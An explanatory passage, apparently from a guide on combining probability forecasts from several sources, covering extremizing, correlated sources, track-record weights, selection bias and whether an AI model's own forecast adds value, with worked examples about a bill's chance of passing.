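
This version moves the forecast away from 50%. A second version moves it away from the base rate:

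combined log-odds = base rate's log-odds + factor × (average log-odds − base rate's log-odds)

In the second version, a factor of 1 gives the log-odds average, and using a factor equal to the number of sources means treating all the evidence as independent. For the bill, a factor of 1.5 raises 70% to about 79% with the first version and about 82% with the second.

Lichtendahl and colleagues note that earlier methods mostly assumed a base rate of 50% or ignored it. This can move the combined forecast in the wrong direction. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, give the example of a region where it rains on 20% of days. A method that assumes a 50% base rate would lower an average forecast of 30% towards zero, but the forecast should go up because it is already above the region's base rate.

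### Why averages tend to be too cautious

The most general argument for extremizing is a theorem that Ranjan and Gneiting published in 2010. If the sources are all calibrated but sometimes disagree, any weighted average of their probabilities that gives weight to at least two differing sources is not calibrated and tends to be too close to the base rate.

For example, suppose two calibrated sources with independent evidence forecast whether 1,000 bills will pass, and half of them do. Each source always gives either 80% or 20%. Both give 80% for 340 of the bills, and 320 of those pass. The average forecast for these bills is 80%, but 94% of them pass.

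Satopää and Ungar, who extend the theorem to forecasts of quantities such as GDP, explain it in terms of how much forecasts vary. The more a calibrated forecaster knows, the more their forecasts vary around the base rate. The forecasts of someone who had all the sources' knowledge should therefore vary at least as much as those of the best-informed source, but taking the average or median reduces the variation.

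The theorem applies only if the sources are calibrated. It implies that the experts can't all be calibrated when one unidentified expert has all the information and linear pooling is exact. It also doesn't give the size of the correction, which can be tiny if the sources share nearly all their evidence.

Jonathan Baron and colleagues identify two causes of the problem in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014). The first is random error near the ends of the probability scale. Suppose a forecaster's evidence supports 95%, but the forecaster misjudges it by 1.5 in log-odds, half the time upwards and half the time downwards. The forecasts are then 99% and 81%, and their mean is only 90%. Such error doesn't affect the median and arguably doesn't affect the average log-odds, which in this example still corresponds to 95%.

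The second cause affects all three methods. A sensible forecaster stays closer to the middle to allow for information they lack, but other forecasters may have that information. If four calibrated people with independent evidence each say 60% and the base rate is 50%, the correct combined forecast is about 84%. An assistant that averages log-odds has mostly dealt with the first cause, so it should not use a factor that someone fitted to averages of probabilities.

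Language models may need a correction for a third reason. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) found that they hedge towards 50%, and suggests that training on human feedback is the likely cause. One model, asked whether a swimming world record that had stood for 14 years would last another month, lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% as a hedge.

Their system averages ten forecasts from separate runs. On questions from ForecastBench, the plain mean had a Brier score of 0.1140, and multiplying its log-odds by the square root of 3, about 1.73, reduced this to 0.1076. All ten runs use the same system, so the improvement probably comes more from correcting the model's hedging than from combining independent evidence. This is a reason to correct a model's forecasts, even a single one, but it doesn't justify using the same factor when averaging forecasts from a market and a columnist.

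### How large the factor should be

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar's model relates the factor to the overlap between sources. It treats the evidence as a large pool of small particles, some positive (favouring the event) and some negative (counting against it). The event happens if their total is positive. Each forecaster sees part of the pool and reports the correct probability given that part. The model assumes a base rate of 50%, and the simplest version also assumes that all forecasters see the same amount of evidence and all pairs have the same overlap.

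If each of n sources sees only a small part of the pool, the factor is approximately:

factor = n / (1 + (n − 1) × overlap)

Here the overlap is the share of one source's evidence that another source also has. The model uses the probit scale, which behaves much like log-odds for forecasts that aren't extreme. Lichtendahl and colleagues' model allows any base rate and gives the same formula for equally informed experts, with the correlation between the experts' evidence replacing the overlap. The table applies the formula to log-odds and shows the result for the bill, measured from its 40% base rate.

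| Overlap between sources | Factor for 2 sources | Factor for 4 sources | Factor for 80 sources | Bill, 4 sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 4.0 | 80 | 99% |
| 25% | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 92% |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 84% |
| 75% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 76% |
| Complete | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 70% |

The overlap matters far more than the choice between linear and log-odds pooling, which changed the bill's forecast by only three points. Even a small overlap changes the factor a lot. With four sources, going from no overlap to 25% reduces it from 4 to 2.3.

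Satopää and his co-authors tested the model on 123 geopolitical questions, using 17 to 34 forecasts per question from superforecasters, the top 1% of participants in a forecasting tournament. For each question, they estimated how much the forecasters' evidence overlapped from the forecasts alone, assuming that people with the same evidence tend to give similar numbers. The Brier score was 0.132 for the mean, 0.128 for log-odds pooling and 0.123 for the model. This is encouraging, but the model would be risky to use on the user's list. It attributes all disagreement to differences in information, so it would treat a columnist's exaggeration as private knowledge.

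Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, choose a factor without estimating the overlap. They pick the one that performs best in its worst case, when the experts' evidence is arranged as unfavorably as possible for the method. They measure performance by how much the method reduces squared error compared with forecasting the base rate, as a percentage of the reduction that someone with all the experts' evidence would achieve.

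With four experts, trusting one at random guarantees 25% of the possible improvement and averaging guarantees 41%. No method that ignores the base rate can guarantee more than 44%. Averaging the forecasts and then moving the average away from the base rate by the right factor guarantees 49%. That factor is about 1.3 for two experts and 1.5 for four, and it approaches the square root of 3 as the number of experts grows.

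The guarantee assumes what Neyman and Roughgarden call projective substitutes, which roughly means that each expert's evidence becomes less valuable as the others' becomes known. Pettigrew's two historians don't meet this condition because each one's document proves the theory only alongside the other's. Suppose each document had a 1% chance of existing, independently of the other. The base rate for the theory is then 0.01%, and each historian forecasts 1%. Even the rule for independent evidence gives only about 50%, although the theory is certainly true.

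The method works for forecasts of any quantity and averages them directly instead of converting them to log-odds, so it can produce impossible probabilities. If four sources all said 95% and the base rate was 40%, a factor of 1.5 would give more than 120%. Applying the factor to log-odds avoids this, but the method's guarantee may not hold there. A method that is best in the worst case may also move the forecast too far or not far enough in an ordinary case. For example, when the experts' evidence is identical, any factor above 1 makes the forecast worse.

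### When to move towards the base rate

Sometimes the average is already too extreme. Lichtendahl and colleagues call the opposite correction anti-extremizing, and one of their models shows why it can be needed. Two experts forecast whether a borrower will default. Neither they nor the decision maker knows the default rate, and all three initially consider every rate equally likely, so the base rate is 50%. Each expert then sees the outcomes of two past loans. The first sees two defaults and forecasts 75%, and the second sees one default and one repayment and forecasts 50%. The mean is 62.5%.

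If they saw four different loans, three defaulted and one was repaid, and the correct probability is 67%. But if they both saw one of the loans, that loan must have defaulted, because the first expert saw only defaults. In that case there were only three loans, two defaults and one repayment, and the correct probability is 60%. The average is too high because it counts the shared default twice.

The same can happen when the sources agree. Suppose two analysts have both seen a leaked vote count that triples the odds of a bill passing, raising the probability from 40% to 67%. Each also has independent private evidence that cuts the odds by a quarter, so each forecasts 60%. Someone with all this evidence would apply both cuts and forecast 53%. Extremizing would move the forecast above 60%, even though both analysts' private evidence lowers the probability.

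Lichtendahl and colleagues combined the forecasts of three machine-learning algorithms for more than a million mortgages and about 73,000 used cars. Their best-fitting method extremized the average about 80% of the time and anti-extremized it the rest. The improvement was small. For the mortgages, the average logarithmic score fell from 0.2347 to 0.2327. The three algorithms had learned from the same records, so each forecast probably reflected little evidence that the others didn't.

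These results are compatible with the theorem that averages are too cautious, because the theorem describes a tendency over many forecasts. Similarly, in Satopää and colleagues' model, a small move outwards is more likely to help than to harm but can always be wrong. To anti-extremize deliberately, the assistant has to know what evidence the forecasters share and which way their private evidence points, and a list of numbers doesn't contain this information.

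### Whether factors from large crowds carry over

Most of the evidence for extremizing comes from crowds, and the best factor for a user's four sources is probably smaller, partly because there are fewer of them. On 899 resolved Metaculus questions, the best factor for average log-odds was about 1.5. If a typical question had 78 forecasters and the formula above is right, a factor of 1.5 implies an overlap of about 66%. With the same overlap, the factor would be about 1.3 for four sources and 1.2 for two. Even these factors may be too high, because some of the benefit on Metaculus came from correcting individual forecasters' underconfidence.

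The same questions do support measuring from the base rate. Neyman and Roughgarden's factor reduced the Brier score of log-odds pooling from 0.116 to 0.111 when measured from 50%, and to 0.106 when measured from 36%, the share of questions that resolved yes. Nobody could have known that share exactly in advance, so the second result somewhat overstates the benefit.

The best factor also varies between datasets. Alur and colleagues found that a factor fitted to other questions from the same benchmark reduced their system's Brier score to 0.1071, while one fitted to a different set of questions reduced it only to 0.1104, losing about half of the benefit. They also found that a factor of 1.72 was best for superforecasters on ForecastBench, whereas Satopää and colleagues report that the average forecast of a superforecaster team often needs little or no extremizing. Those teams shared information,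 which would explain the difference, but an assistant that knew only that its sources were superforecasters couldn't choose between these factors.

The user's sources also differ from tournament forecasters, who answer the same question under the same scoring rule, and many of whom have practised. The columnist has no such incentive to be calibrated. If sources overstate their departures from the base rate, the assistant should divide the extremizing factor by the amount of overstatement. Four sources that share half their evidence would otherwise call for a factor of 1.6, so if they all overstate by 1.6 times, their average needs no extremizing.

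The user's selection of forecasts is another problem. Suppose a user who hopes the bill will pass has read twenty forecasts and pasted in the four most memorable. Agreement among those four is better evidence of how the user chose them than of whether the bill will pass, and extremizing would exaggerate the resulting bias.

### When to extremize, and by how much

The assistant should move the forecast away from the average only if it has reason to believe that the sources are roughly calibrated and that each has substantial evidence the others lack. Even then, it should keep the average if plausible base rates lie on both sides of it. With a base rate of 40%, a factor of 1.5 raises the bill's forecast from 70% to 82%. If comparable bills passed 80% of the time, the same factor would lower the forecast from 70% to 65%.

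When these conditions are met, the assistant should measure from the base rate and choose the factor based on the estimated overlap between sources. For a handful of sources that mostly follow the same news, about 1.2 is reasonable. A factor of 1.5 suits four sources that did largely separate work, such as a vote count, a statistical model, interviews with committee members and a review of the sponsor's record. A larger factor would be hard to justify without past forecasts from the same sources. The assistant should multiply the odds in full only when it knows how each source got its evidence and can confirm that the evidence is independent.

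The assistant can avoid moving too far from the average by checking how often the event would have to happen for the move to help. Under the Brier score, replacing one forecast with another helps on average only if the true frequency is closer to the new number. Moving from 70% to 82% helps only if events like this one happen more than 76% of the time. If the assistant wouldn't defend that claim, it should make a smaller move or none.

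The user's list gives no sign that the four sources are calibrated or worked separately, so the assistant keeps its forecast for the bill at 70%. If it learned that they were calibrated and shared about three-quarters of their evidence, it could raise the forecast to 76%.

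## Judging how reliable and how independent the sources are

The 70% forecast for the bill gives the four sources equal weight and treats them as independent. Suppose the user now pastes in the column behind the 90% forecast, and the columnist argues only that the statistical model gives 80% and such models are usually too cautious. The columnist has no evidence about the bill that the model lacks, so the assistant should drop the 90%. Log-odds pooling of the other three forecasts gives 60%. Dropping the columnist's forecast changes the answer by ten points, compared with three for the choice between linear and log-odds pooling.

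### What to find out about each source

For each source, the assistant should try to find out how accurate its past forecasts were, what information it had and when, what the people behind it gain from being believed, and whether it relies on another source on the list.

A useful record consists of forecasts the source made in advance on similar questions, including the ones it got wrong. Reputation is a poor substitute for such a record. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who has studied expert judgment since the 1980s, writes in the magazine Resources that good forecasting does not correlate with citations or status. A record can also be misleading if the source already had the answers. Douven ranked 15 language models on 208 questions, many of them resolved before the models' training data ended, and again on 94 resolved afterwards. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth, and the much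 smaller Llama 3.1 8B rose from fourteenth to sixth. The bill's statistical model could have the same problem if its developers tested it on the bills they had used to build it.

The date of a forecast also affects its accuracy. On Douven's 208 questions, the prediction market's Brier score improved from 0.204 using September 2024 prices to 0.132 using August 2025 prices and 0.098 using closing prices. (Where nobody had traded by September 2024, Douven used the opening price.) A source that forecasts a week before each vote will therefore have a better record than an equally skilled one that forecasts three months ahead, so the assistant should compare records over similar lead times.

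A source's motives matter because they affect how surprising its prediction is. Suppose 40% of bills pass, and sponsors' offices publicly predict defeat for 2% of the bills that go on to pass and 20% of those that fail. If a bill's sponsor predicts defeat, the probability of passage falls from 40% to about 6%. Opponents might predict defeat for 80% of the bills that pass and 95% of those that fail, so the same prediction from them lowers the probability only to about 36%.

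An assistant can often tell from a source's text that it relies on another source. In Steinhardt and Jagadeesan's interest-rate example, the *Forbes* writer started from market expectations, and the futures price was already on the list. Two forecasts may also rely on the same information from outside the list, such as a leaked vote count. The independence of a prediction market is particularly hard to judge, because its traders may have read both the columnist and the statistical model's published output.

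### Copied and independent reports

An assistant cannot tell from the forecasts alone whether one source copied another. Suppose half of all bills pass, and two sources, each right 70% of the time, both predict that a bill will pass. The probability of passage is 70% if the second source copied the first, but 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or about 84%, if they worked independently.

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves that no rule that uses only the reports and their accuracy can be right in both cases. (In a Sybil attack, one person uses many false identities.) An answer of 77% is off by about 7 points in either case, and any other answer is off by more in one of them.

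An estimate of how often sources copy each other helps. If half of such pairs are copies, agreement raises the chance that a pair is copied from 50% to 63%, because copies always agree and independent pairs agree only 58% of the time. The probability of passage is then 75%. This figure is calibrated over many agreeing pairs, although it is too high for every copied pair and too low for every independent one.

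Checking whether two articles read alike may not show whether one copied the other. Bara tested an automated version of this check. Runs of a small language model estimated fictional companies' revenue from short memos, and a program grouped the resulting reports by how similar their explanations were. The number of groups changed by 1.4 on average when the evidence was presented differently, but by only 0.04 when the number of separate sources of evidence changed fourfold.

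The sources' citations are better evidence. A shared citation establishes some overlap, but sources without one may still not be independent. As Bara notes, sources may hide or misstate where their information came from, and two separate datasets can share a flaw that nobody has recorded. The assistant should be equally careful with a label such as "independent analysis" in the user's text. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a claimed origin changes the weight models give to a report even when nothing confirms the claim.

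### How many independent sources a list is worth

Most sources on a list fall somewhere between copying each other and being fully independent. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth the same as a smaller number of independent ones. If k sources are equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation ρ, that number is:

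equivalent independent sources = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the sources' reports among cases with the same true outcome. It is 0 for independent sources and 1 for copies. Four sources with a correlation of 0.5 count as 4 / 2.5, or 1.6 independent ones. Adding more sources with the same correlation can never raise the total above 1/ρ, which is 2 here. The same expression gave the extremizing factor for sources with overlapping evidence. Bara shows that it is exact when each report equals the truth plus a normally distributed error, with all errors equally large and equally correlated. Otherwise it is an approximation.

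Bara's memos show how low the limit can be. Each revenue estimate could be wrong because the memo was misleading or because the language model misread it. The memo accounted for about a third of the variance in the errors. If the misreadings had been independent, any number of readers of one memo would have been worth at most about three independent reports. But the readers were all runs of the same model, and their misreadings had a correlation of 0.72, which raises ρ to about 0.81 and lowers the limit to about 1.2.

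Treating forecasts that share a source as independent makes the combined result far too confident. When Bara combined 32 reports on one memo as if they were independent, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 26% of the time, compared with 94% for a single report. With 16 reports on 16 separate memos, intervals calculated the same way contained the true value 93% of the time. A user who asks one chatbot the same question ten times and pastes in the answers has supplied little more information than a single forecast would.

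Forecasts from different systems can also be closely related. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a US forecasting hub combined the predictions of 28 models. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) calculates that the combination would have improved accuracy by 97% if the models had been unbiased and their errors independent. The actual improvement was 34%.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three language models from different companies to forecast 568 questions from Metaculus. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people and concludes that the models amount to one noisy source. By the formula, three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent ones.

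That is probably too low, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so an outcome that surprises everyone counts as a shared error. On this measure, even the errors of the two calibrated sources in the earlier example, which had independent evidence and always forecast 80% or 20%, would have a correlation of 0.64. The models in the study, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are also old.

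*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) measured more directly what each model adds. It tested every way of dividing five forecasts among five models, with at most three from any one model, on 113 Metaculus questions. The best combination used two forecasts from a model trained for forecasting and one each from Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but excluding it lowered the score most, by 1.7 points on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1, since each could largely replace the other. With only 113 questions, the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact figures.

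A user's list is likely to contain clusters of related sources, so applying a single correlation to the whole list would wrongly reduce the weights of the independent ones. *Split the Labor* (2026) proposes grouping sources that share an origin and reducing weights only within each group. In a group of m sources with correlation ρ, each source gets a weight of 1 / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), while an ungrouped source keeps a weight of 1. The paper presents this as an approximation and does not test the grouping rule. The table applies the rule to the bill, grouping the model with the columnist.

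| Relation between the model and the columnist | Log-odds pooling of the bill |
|---|---|
| Independent (ρ = 0) | 70% |
| Partly dependent (ρ = 0.5) | 66% |
| One opinion, unclear whose (ρ = 1) | 64% |
| Columnist known to repeat the model, and dropped | 60% |

The last two rows differ because the assistant uses a different figure for the pair in each. If it can't tell who copied whom, it has to average the two forecasts, which gives 86%. If it knows that the columnist started from the model's 80% and exaggerated, it can use the 80%.

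Reducing weights by group also loses some information. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) works through a case where three reports come from one source. If two favour the event and one doesn't, together they are worth exactly one favourable report, the same as if they were independent. This holds however strong the dependence is, short of complete copying, so in this case a discount is needed only when all three agree.

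### What the probabilities leave out

Even if an assistant knows exactly how the forecasts are correlated, it can't recover facts that the probabilities don't contain. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, give an example in which one AI agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one arrived. Both types are equally likely, so each agent correctly gives a 50% chance that the right connector arrived. Any reasonable way of combining these two forecasts gives 50%. If the agents instead tell each other which connector was ordered and which one arrived, they can determine whether the two match.

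Chu and Shen tested language models on 60 cases of this kind, which also involved capacity and temperature limits. Combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 cases, while passing the product details to a final model did so in all 60. The two larger models had calculated their own probabilities exactly, so the lower accuracy came from reducing the facts to a probability.

Probabilities are sometimes enough. In another of their tasks, three agents had all seen the same inspection report on a machine, and each also had a private sensor reading. The readings were independent given the machine's state. A rule that added up the agents' evidence but counted the inspection only once recovered the exact posterior in every case. Probabilities are not enough when one source's fact changes the meaning of another's, as with Pettigrew's two historians.

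Suppose the analyst gives the bill a 35% chance because the deciding senator will support it only if its leaders remove a tax clause. If another article on the list reports that they removed the clause this morning, the analyst's own reasoning now implies a much higher probability. The assistant should therefore read the reasons behind the forecasts whenever it can. If the user has pasted only numbers, asking for the links may help more than adjusting the weights.

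### Weighting sources by their record

If the sources' errors are independent and have no consistent direction, the best weights for an average are proportional to 1/variance, as Steinhardt and Jagadeesan show. A source whose errors are typically twice as large as another's gets a quarter as much weight. Steinhardt tends to give such a source about half as much weight, mainly because errors are rarely independent, but is not confident that this is correct.

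Such weights often change the combined forecast little. Suppose the columnist is dropped and the market's errors are half as large as those of the model and the analyst, so the market gets four times the weight of each. The bill's forecast rises only from 60% to 61%, because the market was already close to the average. If the analyst had the better record instead, the forecast would fall to about 48%. The assistant should therefore focus on checking the records of sources whose forecasts are far from the rest.

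When errors are correlated, the best weight for a source can be negative. If one source's errors are twice as large as another's and the two have a correlation of 0.8, the best weights are 133% for the better source and −33% for the worse one. The worse source tends to magnify the better one's mistakes, so the gap between their forecasts is a clue to which way the better one is wrong. Negative weights depend heavily on the estimated correlation, so nobody should use them without a long record.

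The best-known method for weighting human experts is Cooke's Classical Model. Analysts ask each expert calibration questions whose answers the expert does not know but the analysts have or will soon get. For each quantity, the expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. Analysts then score the expert on statistical accuracy and informativeness (Colson and Cooke, 2017, *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*). Statistical accuracy measures how plausible the results would be if the expert's ranges were right. For example, if an expert's 90% ranges were right, the chance of 7 or more out of 10 true values falling outside them would be about 1 in 100,000. Informativeness is higher when the ranges are narrower. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts below a threshold of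 statistical accuracy usually get no weight.

Cooke's method can produce very unequal weights. *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients* used it to estimate the risk of death within 30 days for a series of hypothetical patients. Two of the nine participants, both surgical residents, received 93% of the weight. Across patients, the estimates ranged from 21% to 63% with equal weights and from 12% to 51% with Cooke's weights.

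Researchers test the method by setting the weights on some of the calibration questions and scoring the weighted forecasts on the rest. Colson and Cooke found that performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies, and *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) found the same in 42 of 49. Cooke invented the method and co-wrote both papers. The weighted forecasts were somewhat less statistically accurate on new questions but considerably more informative. Earlier tests by other researchers had mixed results. One found an advantage in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance, and another found no significant difference across 40. Colson and Cooke argue that those tests were biased against performance weights because they left out one question at a time.

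In economics, combined forecasts often do worse with weights based on past accuracy than with equal weights, a finding known as the forecast combination puzzle. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, a leading explanation is that the possible gain from better weights is usually small, and smaller than the error in estimating them. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) adds that two sets of weights have to be surprisingly different before the combined forecasts differ meaningfully.

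A short record is weak evidence of which source is more accurate. Suppose the market's long-run Brier score is 0.18 and the analyst's is 0.20, and the gap between them on a single bill has a standard deviation of 0.2. After ten bills, the analyst would still have the better record about 38% of the time. It would take about 400 bills for the true gap to be twice its standard error.

These results are compatible with Cooke's because his experts differ so much in quality. In Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the best expert's statistical accuracy was typically hundreds of thousands of times that of the worst, and a few questions are enough to detect a difference that large. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers among the members of each panel and found that luck almost certainly could not produce such differences.

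Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, found a similar pattern when they adapted Cooke's method to language models answering exam questions. Weighting the models by performance raised accuracy on one test from 93.9% to 94.0% for three strong models, and from 92.1% to 94.3% for a more varied panel of seven. The method requires sources to answer questions with known answers. A user could test a chatbot this way but probably couldn't test a newspaper columnist.

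For most lists of forecasts, the assistant should give equal weight to the sources it considers credible and independent. It should use unequal weights when a source's track record covers many comparable questions or when the sources obviously differ in quality.

### Correcting an overconfident source

When a source is informative but exaggerates, the assistant should correct its forecasts before weighting them. If a columnist's 90% forecasts come true 70% of the time, the assistant should read "90%" as 70% and then decide how much weight to give it. Reducing the weight alone would leave the exaggerated figure in the average and lose some of what the columnist knows.

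When each level has too few forecasts to do this directly, the assistant can shrink every forecast's departure from the base rate by the same factor. This is the formula for extremizing from the base rate, with a single source and a factor below 1.

With a 40% base rate and a factor of 0.5, the columnist's 90% becomes 71%. If the columnist has evidence of their own and stays on the list, the log-odds pooled forecast for the bill falls from 70% to 63%. The assistant should base the factor on the columnist's past forecasts, because choosing it on the grounds that 90% seems too high would replace the columnist's opinion with the assistant's.

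Some sources consistently err in one direction. The three models in Spiro's study overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The assistant could subtract such a bias from a source's forecasts, but only if the record of its past forecasts covers similar questions and the same version of the model.

### Weights learned from panels of language models

Language models can answer thousands of questions, which makes it much easier to learn weights for them than for people. Peng and colleagues learned weights for 70 models in 16 groups. The models in each group had all answered at least 1,000 of the same questions, and about half of these were used to set the weights. As with the equal-weight averages, the aim was for two weaker models to match or beat the best model in their group. Learned weights raised the share of pairs that did so from 6.2% to 28.1% with linear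 pooling, but only from 4.6% to 7.5% with log-odds pooling.

In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one pair of models, combined by learned linear pooling, matched or beat the best model. But the researchers identified the successful pairs from their scores on the test questions, so the result doesn't show that anyone could have picked them in advance. The random split could also put closely related questions, such as whether it will rain in two cities and whether it will rain in only one of them, in both the training and test sets. The learned weights did not have to sum to 1, so they could correct a shared tendency to overestimate as well as favour the better model. In log-odds pooling, such weights can also shrink an overconfident source's forecasts towards 50%.

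Douven had far fewer questions, using 160 to set the weights of 15 models and 94 to test them. A logistic regression, a form of weighted sum, had a Brier score of 0.241, compared with 0.313 for the simple average. The size of a model's weight had almost no relation to its accuracy, but models whose errors were more independent of the others' tended to get larger weights. Nine of the 15 weights were negative.

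Douven concludes that the benefit comes from combining different patterns of error. Part of it may simply come from staying near 50%, which helps with forecasters this overconfident, as it did for linear pooling. A formula using only the difference between two models' forecasts scored 0.243, nearly as well as the regression, and it can only give answers between 27% and 73%.

A user can't copy the weights from either study because they apply to particular models answering particular kinds of questions, and a list containing a market, an analyst and a columnist has no comparable track record. But the benefit of using sources that make different mistakes still applies. If the user can add one more forecast, a moderately accurate source with its own evidence may be more useful than a second excellent source that relies on the same reports as the first.

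### How the user chose the sources

The user's list may be biased even if every source on it is reliable and independent. Suppose twenty forecasts of whether a bill will pass average 50%, with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds. If the user keeps only the four highest, those four will average about 79%. No weighting of the four can correct this, because the evidence that the bill will fail is in the sixteen forecasts the user left out.

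A user may bias the selection of forecasts without meaning to. A search for "bill expected to pass" will mostly find people who expect it to pass. Picking the most extreme forecast on each side may leave the average roughly unchanged but make the disagreement look larger. Taking the first four forecasts in a list sorted by date does no harm in itself, because the choice doesn't depend on what they predict.

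The risk is greatest when there are many sources of the same kind. There may be only two or three markets on a bill but hundreds of columnists writing about it, and a columnist who says 90% is more likely to catch the user's attention than one who says 55%. This would be a reason to be wary of the highest forecast even if the columnist on the user's list had not copied the model.

The assistant can ask how the user found the sources and whether the user omitted any. If it can search the web, it can also look for other forecasts, using neutral search terms. If it finds that the user kept only favourable forecasts, it should add the missing ones or start from the source that was hardest to cherry-pick, which is often the market.

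If the assistant can't find out how the user chose the sources, it should not extremize. *Evidence-Aware MapReduce for Forkable Compute* (2026) similarly recommends that a system combining the work of many AI agents record which results it selected. If the system can't establish how those results depend on one another, it should not report the narrower range that independence would justify.

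## Whether the assistant should add its own forecast

The 70% forecast for the bill relies entirely on sources the user chose. An assistant that can search the web might research the bill and arrive at its own forecast of 55%. If the user asked for an average or a summary of opinion, the assistant should leave its forecast out, however good it is. If the user wants to know how likely the bill is to pass, the assistant can treat its forecast as a fifth source. It should then consider how accurate such forecasts tend to be and what evidence this one adds.

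### How accurate AI forecasters are

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into sub-questions, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models. The difference in accuracy between it and the superforecasters was not statistically significant (p = 0.41). It also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction platforms, which no AI system had done before. However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and its comparison extrapolates from them.

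Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply from a company that sells human forecasts, objects that some of the platform questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, only require looking things up. It adds that nobody has established whether the top systems forecast independently or largely repeat market prices. The forecasts of an older model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with market prices. A system that copies the market can be very accurate, but it adds no information to a list of forecasts that already includes the market's.

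Metaculus compares bots with professional forecasters whose predictions the bots can't see. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). The professionals' lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. On yes-or-no questions, the score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. A gap of 0.26 points therefore means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 0.3% lower, in relative terms, than the professionals did.

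A team of all 274 bots lost by 12.08 points, which corresponds to a probability about 11% lower. Parity was therefore found only for the best bots, and an assistant can't assume it forecasts as well as they do. Four of the ten individual professionals also beat every bot.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Specialists Alexander consulted thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters at these questions. Both people and AI systems have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it has since done so.

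### A general assistant answering in one turn

Most of the systems that match professionals are specialised. They search repeatedly, forecast several times and combine the results. Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them. Metaculus' *FutureEval* similarly estimates that good scaffolding, the software that organises a model's research and forecasts, adds the equivalent of about nine months of progress in the underlying models.

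Search probably matters most. In August 2025, Alur and colleagues tested their system on live prediction-market questions, 64 of which closed within about ten days. With search, the system had a Brier score of 0.100, slightly better than the market's 0.111. Without search, it scored 0.361, much worse than always answering 50%. Search helped less on ForecastBench, improving the score from 0.123 to 0.114. Recent news presumably matters more for questions that are about to close, as the question about the bill will be in June.

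Out-of-date knowledge is only one weakness of models without search. The average forecast of the models that Douven tested had about twice the Brier score of market prices from August 2025, when the training data of the most up-to-date model ended. The market was therefore much more accurate even without later news.

An assistant without search may know nothing about the bill except that 40% of comparable bills pass. Its own forecast would then be 40%, and adding it as an equal fifth source would lower the combined forecast from 70% to 65%. That drop would come only from counting the base rate a second time. An assistant that can't look up current events should normally leave its own forecast out.

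### Why a less accurate forecast can still help

An assistant doesn't have to be more accurate than the market to improve on it. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, work out when a model's forecast helps. Suppose the combined forecast starts from the market's probability and moves some fraction of the way towards the model's:

combined forecast = market + weight × (model − market)

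The weight that gives the best expected Brier score is:

best weight = −average of [(model − market) × (market − outcome)] / average of (model − market)²

The best weight on the model's forecast is positive if the model tends to be below the market when the market is too high, and above it when the market is too low. For example, suppose a market gives many events a 70% chance, a model gives them 55%, and 67% of them happen. The market is 3 points too high and the model is 12 points too low. The best weight is 0.15 × 0.03 / 0.15², or 0.2, which moves the forecast from 70% to 67%. If 70% of the events had happened, the best weight would have been zero. If 73% had happened, it would have been negative, because the forecast should then have moved up from 70%, away from the model's 55%.

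Tiwari and colleagues tested whether adding a language model's forecast improves on existing ones, using 4,974 resolved questions for which a market, a crowd of forecasters or a statistical model had already given a probability. Four open-weight language models forecast the same questions without searching the web or seeing that probability. The best of the four had a Brier score 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts. The researchers then combined model forecasts with the existing ones, using weights learned from earlier questions separately for each source of existing forecasts. The combination was 3.35% better than the existing forecasts alone. On a separate set of 1,173 later questions, the gain was similar in size but not statistically significant.

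Alur and colleagues ran a comparable test with a stronger system that could search. The table shows Brier scores from both studies.

| Questions | Existing forecast | AI alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
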